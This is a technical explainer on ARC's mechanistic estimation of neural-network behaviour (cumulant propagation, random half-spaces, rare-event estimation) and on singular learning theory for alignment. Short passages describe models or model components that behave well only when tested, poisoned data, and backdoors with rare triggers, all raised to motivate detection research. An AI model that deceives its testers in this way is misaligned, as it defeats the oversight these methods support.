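Instead of formally defining "mechanistic", ARC offered a rule of thumb in 2025 that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Winer's more careful rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This applies to a network's parts as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't treat them as correlated in general on that basis. Nor can it construct a complicated object from the weights, test it 100 times and rely on the average.

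Under this rule, an estimator may still choose at random which parts of a problem to study closely, as long as it doesn't assume the other parts are like the ones it studied.

Winer connects the rule to deception. A model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it would defeat any method that extrapolates from tests, and a component of a model might do the same. He wants to break a network into pieces too simple to be deceptive and too independent to "conspire". Studying one neuron at a time would fail because deception would depend on how the neurons interact.

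Winer makes an exception for data. An estimator can't deduce how often users ask for help with homework rather than with relationships, so it has to learn this from examples. He thinks this is safe because, unless someone has poisoned the data, nothing has optimised the users' requests to look good to people or to fool them. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them.

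The summary of Hilton's talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. The principle can't do this yet, because one of its conditions is that the estimator be mechanistic.

### An example from number theory

Winer illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function, $\lambda$. To find $\lambda(i)$, one counts the primes that multiply together to make $i$, including repeats. An even count gives a value of 1 and an odd count gives $-1$, so $\lambda(12) = -1$ because $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$. The problem is to estimate

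$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i),$$

which determines what fraction of the first 1.07 billion whole numbers have an even number of prime factors.

Factorising 10,000 randomly chosen numbers and averaging their values of $\lambda$ typically gives an estimate of $S$ with an error of about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. Someone who presumes instead that the values of $\lambda$ behave like independent coin flips will guess that $S = 0$ without factorising anything. The sum of $2^{30}$ coin flips, each worth $+1$ or $-1$, is typically about $\sqrt{2^{30}} = 32{,}768$ away from zero, so the error in $S$ should be about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Sampling would need about a billion samples to do as well, as many as there are numbers in the sum.

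If the 10,000 sampled values happen to average 0.01, sampling gives an estimate of 0.01. A mechanistic estimator corrects only those 10,000 values, so its estimate is $100/2^{30}$, or about $10^{-7}$.

This guess is only as good as the presumption of independence. In June 2026 Winer noted that the presumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the primes. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

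The theorem settles how fast the sum can grow. Write $L(x)$ for the sum of $\lambda(i)$ over all $i$ up to $x$. As Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*, explains, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every $\delta > 0$,

$$|L(x)| \le C_\delta\, x^{1/2+\delta}$$

for some constant $C_\delta$ that depends on $\delta$. So it is now certain that the average $L(x)/x$ shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{x}$. But this statement gives no value for the constant, so it does not prove an error of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ at $x = 2^{30}$. It also leaves open whether $L(x)$ stays within a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{x}$. If a further conjecture, the linear independence of the zeros, is true, it does not.

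Even with the theorem, the values of $\lambda$ are not independent, because $\lambda(ab) = \lambda(a)\lambda(b)$, so $\lambda(2)$ and $\lambda(3)$ determine $\lambda(6)$. The presumption of independence gives a good estimate of this sum because the dependence largely cancels out, but it could still fail for a different question about the same numbers.

The function also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. After calculations up to $x = 1{,}500$, George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that $L(x)$ is never positive for $x \ge 2$. According to Humphries, the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

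### Why the claim is only to match sampling

Structure can reduce the number of runs needed by far more than it does here. In ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, knowing that they are independent reduces the number from about $10^{18}$ to about 3 million. The reduction depends entirely on that knowledge. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, and multiplying the three probabilities would underestimate it by a factor of $10^{12}$.

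ARC doesn't expect such savings everywhere, because some of what a network does is accidental. It gives the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits. Presuming independence suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A difference that large over $2^{100}$ inputs can't be chance, so ARC argues that some structure must cause it.

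Several gates might reuse the same input. The explanation can then describe the resulting correlation, and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Or only ten of the bits might affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then lists the ten bits, and the estimator runs the circuit on every combination.

If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check 512 combinations and assume an average of 0.5 for the others. If the outputs are like coin flips, the mean squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. The improvement is modest, and further insight would not reduce the error more, because nothing explains which combinations give a 1.

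ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The principle does not guarantee this, and only matching sampling would be of very little use for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a small probability $p$, the principle allows a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2 p$, and an estimate of zero has a squared error of $p^2$. An estimate of zero therefore satisfies the principle for any budget below about $1/p$ runs. In the example of the three conditions, an estimator that always answered zero could match sampling up to $10^{18}$ runs.

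### Intersections of random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved under the new aim was geometric. Each of $k$ random unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in $n$-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points $x$ for which $v_t \cdot x \ge 0$. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all $k$ half-spaces, which is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer random ReLU network is active. The vectors are part of the context $c$ and there are no other weights, so the estimator needs no explanation.

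Each half-space contains half of all points, so presuming independence gives $2^{-k}$. ARC's algorithm improves on this by dealing with the vectors one at a time. Let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if $x$ lies in the half-space of $v_t$ and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product $h_1 h_2 \cdots h_k$, which is too complicated to store exactly, so the algorithm keeps an approximation:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
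2. Multiply the current function by the next $h_t$.
3. Replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most $d$ that is closest to it in mean squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vectors are left, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

With two vectors one can do this by hand. If $d = 0$, step 3 keeps only the average of the function, and the final answer is 1/4. If $d = 1$, it also keeps the direction in which the function increases. When the coordinates of $x$ come from a standard bell curve, $h_1$ becomes $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,v_1 \cdot x$. Multiplying by $h_2$ and averaging gives

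$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\rho}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{where } \rho = v_1 \cdot v_2,$$

and the true answer is $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$. In 100 dimensions, a typical size for $\rho$ is 0.1. For $\rho = 0.1$ the estimate is 0.26592 and the true value is 0.26594. An estimate from 100 random points would typically be off by about 0.04.

A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has roughly $n^d$ coefficients, so a higher degree takes more computation. ARC chooses the largest $d$ for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 samples allows degree two and a budget of a million allows degree three. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary linear regression would take time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is too slow. ARC instead builds the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a bell curve. This reduces the running time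 to about $k(\log 1/\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with about $kn/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC has no general solution for vectors drawn from a normal distribution that varies more in some directions than in others, or for vectors produced by a learning algorithm.

### Other random products

ARC also extended the method to other problems during 2025. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which the network is a product of simple random factors,

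$$M(c,x) = F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x) \cdots F(c_k,x).$$

Random half-spaces fit this form, and so does random #3-SAT, the problem of counting the solutions of a random logic formula. A solution must satisfy all $k$ of the formula's clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_4$ or not $x_7$". A random assignment satisfies a typical clause with probability 7/8, so presuming independence gives an estimate of $(7/8)^k$ for the fraction of assignments that are solutions. The true fraction differs because clauses share variables. The permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones also fits, since up to a constant it is an average over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column.

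The algorithms alternate between two steps, which ARC calls deduction and projection. Deduction multiplies in the next factor exactly, and projection simplifies the result before it becomes unmanageable. The difficulty is deciding what to discard. Let $g$ be the product so far and $f$ the product of the remaining factors, so that the answer is the average of $f(x)g(x)$. The distribution of $f$ is known in advance, so ARC can work out which features of $g$ are likely to matter. It treats functions as vectors, computes the average of the matrix $ff^{\mathsf T}$, and keeps only the part of $g$ that lies in the span of the $m$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

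The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of $f$, so the largest one left out is at most $1/(m+1)$ of that total. The mean squared error from one simplification therefore falls at least as fast as $1/m$, so this can keep up with sampling, whose error also falls as $1/m$ with $m$ samples. The remaining difficulty is finding the eigenvectors and doing the projection quickly enough, which ARC has generally managed only for problems with a lot of symmetry.

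On half-spaces and #3-SAT, ARC's methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. On permanents of matrices of zeros and ones, they compare less well with sampling. In 2025 ARC also listed permanents of matrices with entries $1$ and $-1$ among its solved problems, but that case turned out to be trivial. The terms are uncorrelated and average to zero, so guessing zero for every uncalculated term is at least as good as sampling.

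These problems have no trained weights, so they don't test the part of the principle that concerns explanations. ARC has some hope of treating a trained network as a random instance of a more complex architecture, which would let it apply similar methods to trained networks. ARC's algorithm for random MLPs also alternates between deduction and projection, but tracks statistics of each layer's activations instead of polynomials.

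## Estimating the average output of a random network from its weights

Those statistics are cumulants, which extend the mean and covariance to measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian (bell curve). Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of a random MLP by tracking its cumulants from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. On wide networks with few layers, this takes a small fraction of the computation that sampling takes to reach the same accuracy.

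### One network and all its inputs

Each network has $n$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, and $n$ outputs. The weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, which keeps ReLU activations about the same size in every layer. Physicists call the average output of one such network over random inputs a quenched average.

An annealed average covers the weights as well as the inputs, and here it is exactly zero for every output because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The average output of a particular network is usually not zero. In a wide network with one hidden layer, it is typically about 0.8 from zero, while the output varies by about 1.2 between inputs.

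The usual theory of wide random networks is annealed, meaning that it averages over the weights. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2024) also calculates cumulants and expands them in powers of $1/n$, but those cumulants describe how outputs vary over random choices of the weights.

With a single hidden layer, the quenched average has an exact formula. A neuron's pre-activation is the number that enters its ReLU. In the first layer, this is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, so it is also Gaussian, with variance $\sigma_i^2 = \sum_j W_{ij}^2$. The average of its ReLU is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and multiplying these averages by the final weight matrix gives the network's average output. A second hidden layer makes the problem harder because its pre-activations are weighted sums of ReLU outputs, and these sums are not Gaussian.

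### A small case by hand

If two neurons have Gaussian pre-activations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $r$, each neuron's output after the ReLU has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the average square from 1 to 1/2, so the variance of each output is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$.

To get the covariance, we can expand the ReLU in Hermite polynomials. The $k$-th coefficient, $\hat\phi_k$, is the average of the function's $k$-th derivative. The slope of the ReLU is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so $\hat\phi_1 = 1/2$. The slope jumps by 1 at zero, so $\hat\phi_2$ is the height of the bell curve there, 0.399. The covariance is then

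$$\text{Cov}[\phi(Z_1), \phi(Z_2)] = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{\hat\phi_k^2}{k!}\, r^k = \frac{r}{4} + \frac{r^2}{4\pi} + \frac{r^4}{48\pi} + \cdots$$

For $r = 0.1$ the first two terms give 0.0258, and the rest add less than a millionth.

Now suppose a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation $Z = \phi(Z_1) - \phi(Z_2)$. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $2 \times 0.341 - 2 \times 0.0258 \approx 0.630$. If we treat $Z$ as Gaussian, we estimate the average of its ReLU as $\sqrt{0.630} \times 0.399 \approx 0.317$. The true value is 0.268. The estimate is too high because $Z$ is far from Gaussian. For example, $Z$ is exactly zero whenever $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are both negative, which happens about 27% of the time.

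This example is a hard case for the Gaussian approximation because the neuron has only two inputs. A neuron in a wide layer has hundreds, so the distribution of its values is much closer to Gaussian, but an accurate estimate still has to correct for the small remaining difference.

### Following the cumulants

The first-order cumulants of a layer are the means of its activations, and the second-order cumulants are their covariances. The third-order cumulant of three neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth-order cumulant of four neurons is the same average for those four, minus the part that the covariances account for. A Gaussian's cumulants of order three and above are all zero, so a list of low-order cumulants describes a distribution as a Gaussian plus corrections.

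In the example, the third cumulant of $Z$ is zero by symmetry and the fourth, $\kappa_4$, is about 0.537. The correction to the average is $\hat\phi_4\,\kappa_4/24$, or about $-0.018$, which lowers the estimate from 0.317 to 0.299 and removes only about a third of the error. But if a neuron had 256 independent inputs of similar weight instead of two, its fourth cumulant would be about 128 times smaller relative to the square of its variance, and the Gaussian estimate would be very close even without the correction.

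Cumulant propagation applies this idea to a whole network, keeping cumulants up to some maximum order $K$:

1. Start with the input distribution, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are all zero.
2. At each matrix multiplication, apply the weight matrix once to every index of every cumulant.
3. At each ReLU, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with a Hermite expansion, and drop the terms that are too small to matter.
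4. After the final matrix multiplication, return the mean.

Step 2 is exact. A mean vector $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$, and a third-order cumulant becomes

$$\kappa'_{abc} = \sum_{i,j,k} W_{ai}\, W_{bj}\, W_{ck}\, \kappa_{ijk}.$$

Processing one index at a time, this takes about $n^{r+1}$ operations for cumulants of order $r$.

The covariance formula links two neurons by one or more copies of their covariance. Step 3 uses a more general version, which adds up all the ways the cumulants of the pre-activations can link a group of neurons. For instance, three neurons can acquire a third-order cumulant because their pre-activations already had one, or because the first is correlated with the second and the second with the third. Means and variances don't appear as separate links because the Hermite coefficients already account for them.

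Dropping terms is safe because higher cumulants are smaller in wide networks. For distinct neurons, a typical covariance between pre-activations is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, a third-order cumulant about $1/n$, and a fourth-order cumulant about $1/n^{3/2}$. Increasing $K$ by one should therefore reduce the mean squared error by a factor of about $n$.

### When the same neuron appears twice

This argument about sizes fails for cumulants that include the same neuron more than once. The simplest is a variance, the covariance of a neuron with itself, which corresponds to $r = 1$ in the hand-worked case. The first term of the series gives 0.25, the first two give 0.330 and the first three give 0.336, while the true variance is 0.341.

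A naive algorithm with $K = 2$ keeps only the first term, so it underestimates the variance by 27%. Greater width would not reduce this error, because $r$ is always 1 for a neuron and itself. Width only reduces the covariance between different neurons. The errors also do not cancel in the next layer, because the variance of a pre-activation there is mostly a sum of these variances multiplied by squared weights, which are all positive.

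Wu and colleagues solve this with what they call power cumulants. They expand powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself. The average of the squared ReLU is 1/2, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the exact variance. For a third-order cumulant that repeats neuron $i$, they use the identity

$$\kappa[X_i, X_i, X_j] = \kappa[X_i^2, X_j] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\kappa[X_i, X_j].$$

Every cumulant on the right involves only distinct neurons, so the algorithm can drop small terms again.

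Another correction is necessary when $K$ is odd. Fourth-order cumulants in which neurons appear in pairs, such as $\kappa[X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j]$, have a typical size of $1/n$ rather than $1/n^{3/2}$. An algorithm with $K = 3$ that ignored them would have a squared error of order $1/n^2$, no better than with $K = 2$. Tracking all the fourth-order cumulants would be expensive, but random weights mix the neurons so evenly that only the total of the paired ones matters at this accuracy. The algorithm therefore keeps one extra number,

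$$\sum_{i,j} \kappa[X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j].$$

For $K = 1$, the corresponding number is the total variance of the layer, so the algorithm tracks only the means and this total. It estimates the variance of each pre-activation by multiplying the average variance in the previous layer by the sum of the neuron's squared weights. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, as the error of sampling would if the number of samples grew with the width.

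Both corrections are essential. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider, and the algorithm performed worse than sampling.

### Where the method came from

Most parts of the method are older. Wu and colleagues trace the approach back to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1999 published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian. Jochen Gast and Stefan Roth derived rules for propagating means and variances through networks in 2018, and Oren Wright and colleagues added covariances in 2024. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022. In the same year, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues explained how to apply it to MLPs with Hermite expansions, and used it to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But their implementation and error analysis concentrated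 on covariances.

The new work extends the method to any order and shows how the error depends on width. ARC stresses that the high-level algorithm is not new, and says it discovered the details that make the algorithm accurate because it changed its aim to beating sampling. The ablation supports this account, since the older idea would not have beaten sampling without the corrections.

### Storing the tensors cheaply

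At width 256, the third-order cumulants form a table of $256^3$ numbers, or about 17 million. For width $n$, multiplying this table by the weights takes on the order of $n^4$ operations per layer, which is most of the algorithm's computation when $K = 3$.

The table has a simpler structure than its size suggests, because much of it comes from chains of covariances. The factorised version of the algorithm writes it as a sum of products,

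$$\kappa_{ijk} = \sum_{s=1}^{J} A_{is}\, B_{js}\, C_{ks},$$

averaged over the orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. To multiply by the weights, it replaces $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $WA$, $WB$ and $WC$ and never writes out the full table. This takes about $n^2 J$ operations. The final estimate is exactly the same as before.

Each layer adds $6n$ products to the sum, so later layers take more computation than earlier ones. In total, the factorised version takes time of order $n^3L^2$, compared with $n^4L$ for the basic version. Judging by the largest terms in Wu and colleagues' operation counts, factorising reduces the number of operations about fivefold at width 256 with four hidden layers, but would increase it beyond roughly 27 layers at that width.

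A similar factorisation works for higher orders. An augmented version also keeps some parts of the next higher cumulants. It is more accurate for the same $K$ but takes more computation.

### What the theorems guarantee

To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, the algorithm uses the smallest $K$ for which $n^{-K} \le \varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove the following bounds, in which constant factors don't count and the width tends to infinity:

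| Method | Time for squared error $\varepsilon^2$ | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Fixed depth |
| Basic cumulant propagation | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Fixed depth, polynomial activation function |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | The same, and $\varepsilon^2$ at most of order $1/n^2$ |

The basic version therefore matches sampling, and the factorised version beats it by a factor of $n$. The last condition excludes coarse estimates, since factorising helps only when $K$ is at least 3. In both cases $\varepsilon$ may shrink like a power of $1/n$ but no faster.

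These comparisons assume the worst-case choice of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon^2$ is exactly $n^{-K}$, sampling takes time $n^{K+2}$, while even the basic algorithm takes only $n^{K+1}$. But $K$ must be a whole number, so a slightly stricter tolerance requires increasing it by one, which removes the algorithm's advantage.

The proof works through the network one layer at a time. Its main lemma shows that when a product of cumulants is linked by shared neurons, its sum over all neurons grows at most in proportion to $n$. For example, the sum of all squared covariances contains $n$ squared variances of roughly constant size and about $n^2$ squared covariances between different neurons, each of size $1/n$, so both parts are of order $n$.

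The theorems bound the error averaged over random weights, so an unusual draw of the weights could still give a poor estimate. They also don't cover the ReLU, which is not a polynomial and so has an infinite Hermite expansion. The evidence for ReLU networks is so far experimental, but Wu and colleagues think the proof could be extended to general activation functions with more work. They expect any fixed number of terms of the cumulant formula to become more accurate as the width grows, though they don't expect the full formula to converge at a fixed width.

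### How it compares in practice

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using values of $K$ from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random draws of the weights. They ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find the true averages.

At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With four layers, the best version at each computational budget beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. With eight hidden layers, the factorised versions did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4.

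The researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did on the shallower networks.

In four-layer networks, the error fell roughly as $n^{-K}$ with width, as the theory predicts, but only when the networks were wide enough. In narrow networks, raising $K$ could make the estimate worse. This fits the two-neuron example, where the departure from a Gaussian was too large for one correction to remove.

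Depth is the more serious problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements at width 256 roughly agree. If so, going from four layers to eight multiplies the error by 16 when $K = 4$. The factorised calculation also takes about 3.6 times as much computation, while a sample takes not quite twice as much and is no less accurate. Together, these reduce the advantage over sampling by a factor of about 30, which is enough to explain why the method loses to sampling at eight layers. ARC says that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and has made this the subject of its open contest.

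Results were similar for the activation functions GELU and tanh. The tanh networks needed constants, called biases, because otherwise every average output would be zero by symmetry. For both functions, the program calculated one-dimensional averages by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points. Wu and colleagues concede that this step arguably involves sampling, and so is arguably not mechanistic, though it never runs the network.

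All these comparisons count floating-point operations. When measured by running time on B200 graphics processors, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but their relative performance was generally worse than the operation counts suggest. The algorithms spent most of their running time on a small share of the operations, which the Python code performed inefficiently.

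The researchers also counted operations for a more efficient program than the one they ran. The cumulant of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is the same whatever order the neurons are listed in. Their program stored and processed every ordering separately, but they left this repeated work out of the counts. For multiplying fourth-order cumulants by the weights, the adjusted count is about 16% of the operations in the straightforward calculation. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, and the researchers expect better code to close most of the gap, but the reported gains do not yet apply to running time.

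### Rare events

The experiment most relevant to safety concerns small probabilities. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the pre-activation is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They used the factorised algorithm with $K = 3$, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

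When the event's probability was about two in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, cumulant propagation's relative error was under 30%. With the same budget, sampling has about a 1% chance of producing the event even once, and if it does, its estimate is about 100 times too high. Its typical relative error is therefore around 1,000%, ten times worse than always answering zero. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. For rarer events, no method did much better than always answering zero.

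The third-order cumulants matter a great deal here. Suppose that a pre-activation has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.05. To first order, this slight skew has no effect on the average of its ReLU. But it makes the pre-activation about 22% more likely to exceed 3 and about 75% more likely to exceed 4.5.

The experiments show the same effect. One alternative estimated the mean and variance of each pre-activation by sampling and then assumed a Gaussian distribution. Most of its error came from ignoring higher cumulants. Another also estimated the third cumulant by sampling, which made it more accurate, but still less accurate than cumulant propagation. So cumulant propagation's advantage comes both from using the third cumulant and from calculating it more accurately than sampling can.

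This result is stronger than the matching sampling principle requires, since an estimate of zero would satisfy the principle at these probabilities. But the events occur when a nearly Gaussian quantity takes a value far in its tail, which is a particularly simple way to be rare. A backdoor, by contrast, rarely activates because its specific trigger is rare, and a few low-order cumulants might not reflect it at all.

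### Training on the estimate

The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so a training program can use it in place of a loss measured on samples. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers.

The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. If $A$ and $B$ are corresponding outputs of the teacher and student, then

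$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

The researchers joined the two networks into one larger network that feeds the same input to both, and estimated all of these terms with $K = 2$. For comparison, they trained a student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same amount of compute per step. Both students trained for 256 steps.

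The student trained on the cumulant estimate learned well, but slightly less efficiently than the one trained on random batches, possibly because the two losses have different kinds of error. The noise from random batches differs at every step and tends to cancel. The cumulant estimate has no noise, but its bias can push the weights in the same direction step after step.

The other likely reason is that the student stops being a random network as soon as training begins. Every size estimate behind the algorithm assumes that the weights are independent, so that large groups of small contributions mostly cancel. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so a high-order cumulant that would be negligible in a random network could be essential in a trained one. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but they have not yet developed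 an algorithm for this.

It is also unknown whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on untrained, random networks as the depth tends to infinity, or at a fixed width as the required error tends to zero. The same questions are open for weights that are not Gaussian or not independent. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which exists for Gaussian noise but not for inputs such as photographs or users' requests, where developers have only examples.

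## Learning theory based on the geometry of the loss

ARC starts from a finished network and tries to work out what it does. Other theorists ask why training produced that network rather than a different one. They use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics, and Jesse Hoogland began applying it to alignment with a research group called Timaeus. In 2026 they and researchers from UK AISI's alignment team founded a larger organisation, Resolution.

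Developers control a network largely through its training data, but many solutions can fit the same data. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right, which became clear only when the coin was somewhere else. Murfet and his colleagues want to understand how data determine which solution training finds, so that developers can choose data that lead to the intended one. UK AISI lists a version of this problem among its open problems.

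### How much room a solution has

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, between $-1$ and $1$, and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is at most $e$ when $w$ is within $e^{1/2}$ of zero, which is an interval of length $2e^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2e^{1/4}$. For $e = 0.0001$, 1% of the possible weights have a loss of at most $e$ when the loss is $w^2$, and 10% do when it is $w^4$.

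The exponent of $e$ is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within $e$ of the minimum shrinks as

$$V(e) \approx c\, e^{\lambda}\, \big(\log \tfrac{1}{e}\big)^{m-1} \qquad \text{as } e \to 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less than $\lambda$. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also express the coefficient in bits: halving the allowed loss takes $\lambda$ more bits of information about the weights. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precise values.

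If a model has $d$ weights and its loss is shaped like a bowl, each weight contributes 1/2 to the coefficient, so $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks usually have a lower coefficient because some changes to their weights leave the loss unchanged. For example, suppose a chain of two neurons multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should output zero. Its loss is $a^2b^2$, up to a constant, so when one weight is zero, the other can take any value. For $e = 0.0001$, the good weights fill about 5.6% of the square in which $a$ and $b$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. For the bowl $a^2 + b^2$, they fill only 0.008%. The chain's coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for the bowl.

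A large network has many possible solutions, so researchers use the local learning coefficient, which considers only weights close to those that training reached.

### When a more complex solution takes over

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights but keeps a probability for every possible set. After $n$ examples, it has multiplied each set's initial probability by $e^{-n \times \text{loss}}$. Around a solution with loss $L$, the sets that still count are those with a loss within about $1/n$ of $L$, and their share of the volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The solution's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy,

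$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the learner puts most of its probability on the solution with the lowest free energy. Watanabe proved this formula with smaller correction terms.

The formula predicts sudden switches. Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The complex solution has the lower free energy when

$$0.01\,n > 5 \log n,$$

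which is true above roughly 4,200 examples. If we ignore the correction terms, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 4,000 examples and 8 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 4,400. At 10,000 examples the simple solution has practically no probability left.

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable however much data there is, and its odds over the other grow as $n$ raised to the difference between the coefficients. The coefficient $\lambda$ also determines the learner's expected error on new examples from the same source, which exceeds the unavoidable error by about $\lambda/n$.

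### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with billions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues, who introduced the local coefficient, estimate it by disturbing the trained weights $w^*$. A program takes small training steps from $w^*$ and adds random noise to each, while an extra term in the loss pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ like a spring. The program records the average loss $\bar{L}$ along the way, and the estimate is

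$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\bar{L} - L(w^*)\big),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the weights wander further. The average loss rises more if the loss is steep in more directions. With a loss of $w^2$ and no spring, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/2. With $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/4.

The spring complicates this. According to a formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a single bowl-shaped direction contributes

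$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s}{1+s},$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the loss holds the weight in place compared with the spring. If the two are equally strong, the estimate is 1/4, the same as for $w^4$ without a spring. A strong spring can therefore make an ordinary direction look degenerate, while a weak one lets the weights leave the neighbourhood altogether.

Ji and colleagues ran into both problems with Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When the spring was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the spring.

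One reply is that samplers can be checked against known answers. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides test networks whose true coefficients can be calculated. Another reply is that many uses need only relative values, such as whether the coefficient rose between two points in training. But relative values are informative only if the sampler stays near the solution. Ji and colleagues kept it there by confining it to a region where the model's predictions hardly change.

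### Stages of training

Timaeus's programme of developmental interpretability uses these measurements to detect when a network forms new internal structure. The theory suggests that this should happen in jumps, and in some simple networks it does. Levine describes a network with no nonlinear function, only matrices multiplied together, for which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations. It learns one pattern in the data at a time. If $s$ is the pattern's strength and $a$ is how much of it the network has learned, then

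$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. When $a$ is close to zero it grows very slowly, then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The network learns stronger patterns earlier, so its loss falls in steps.

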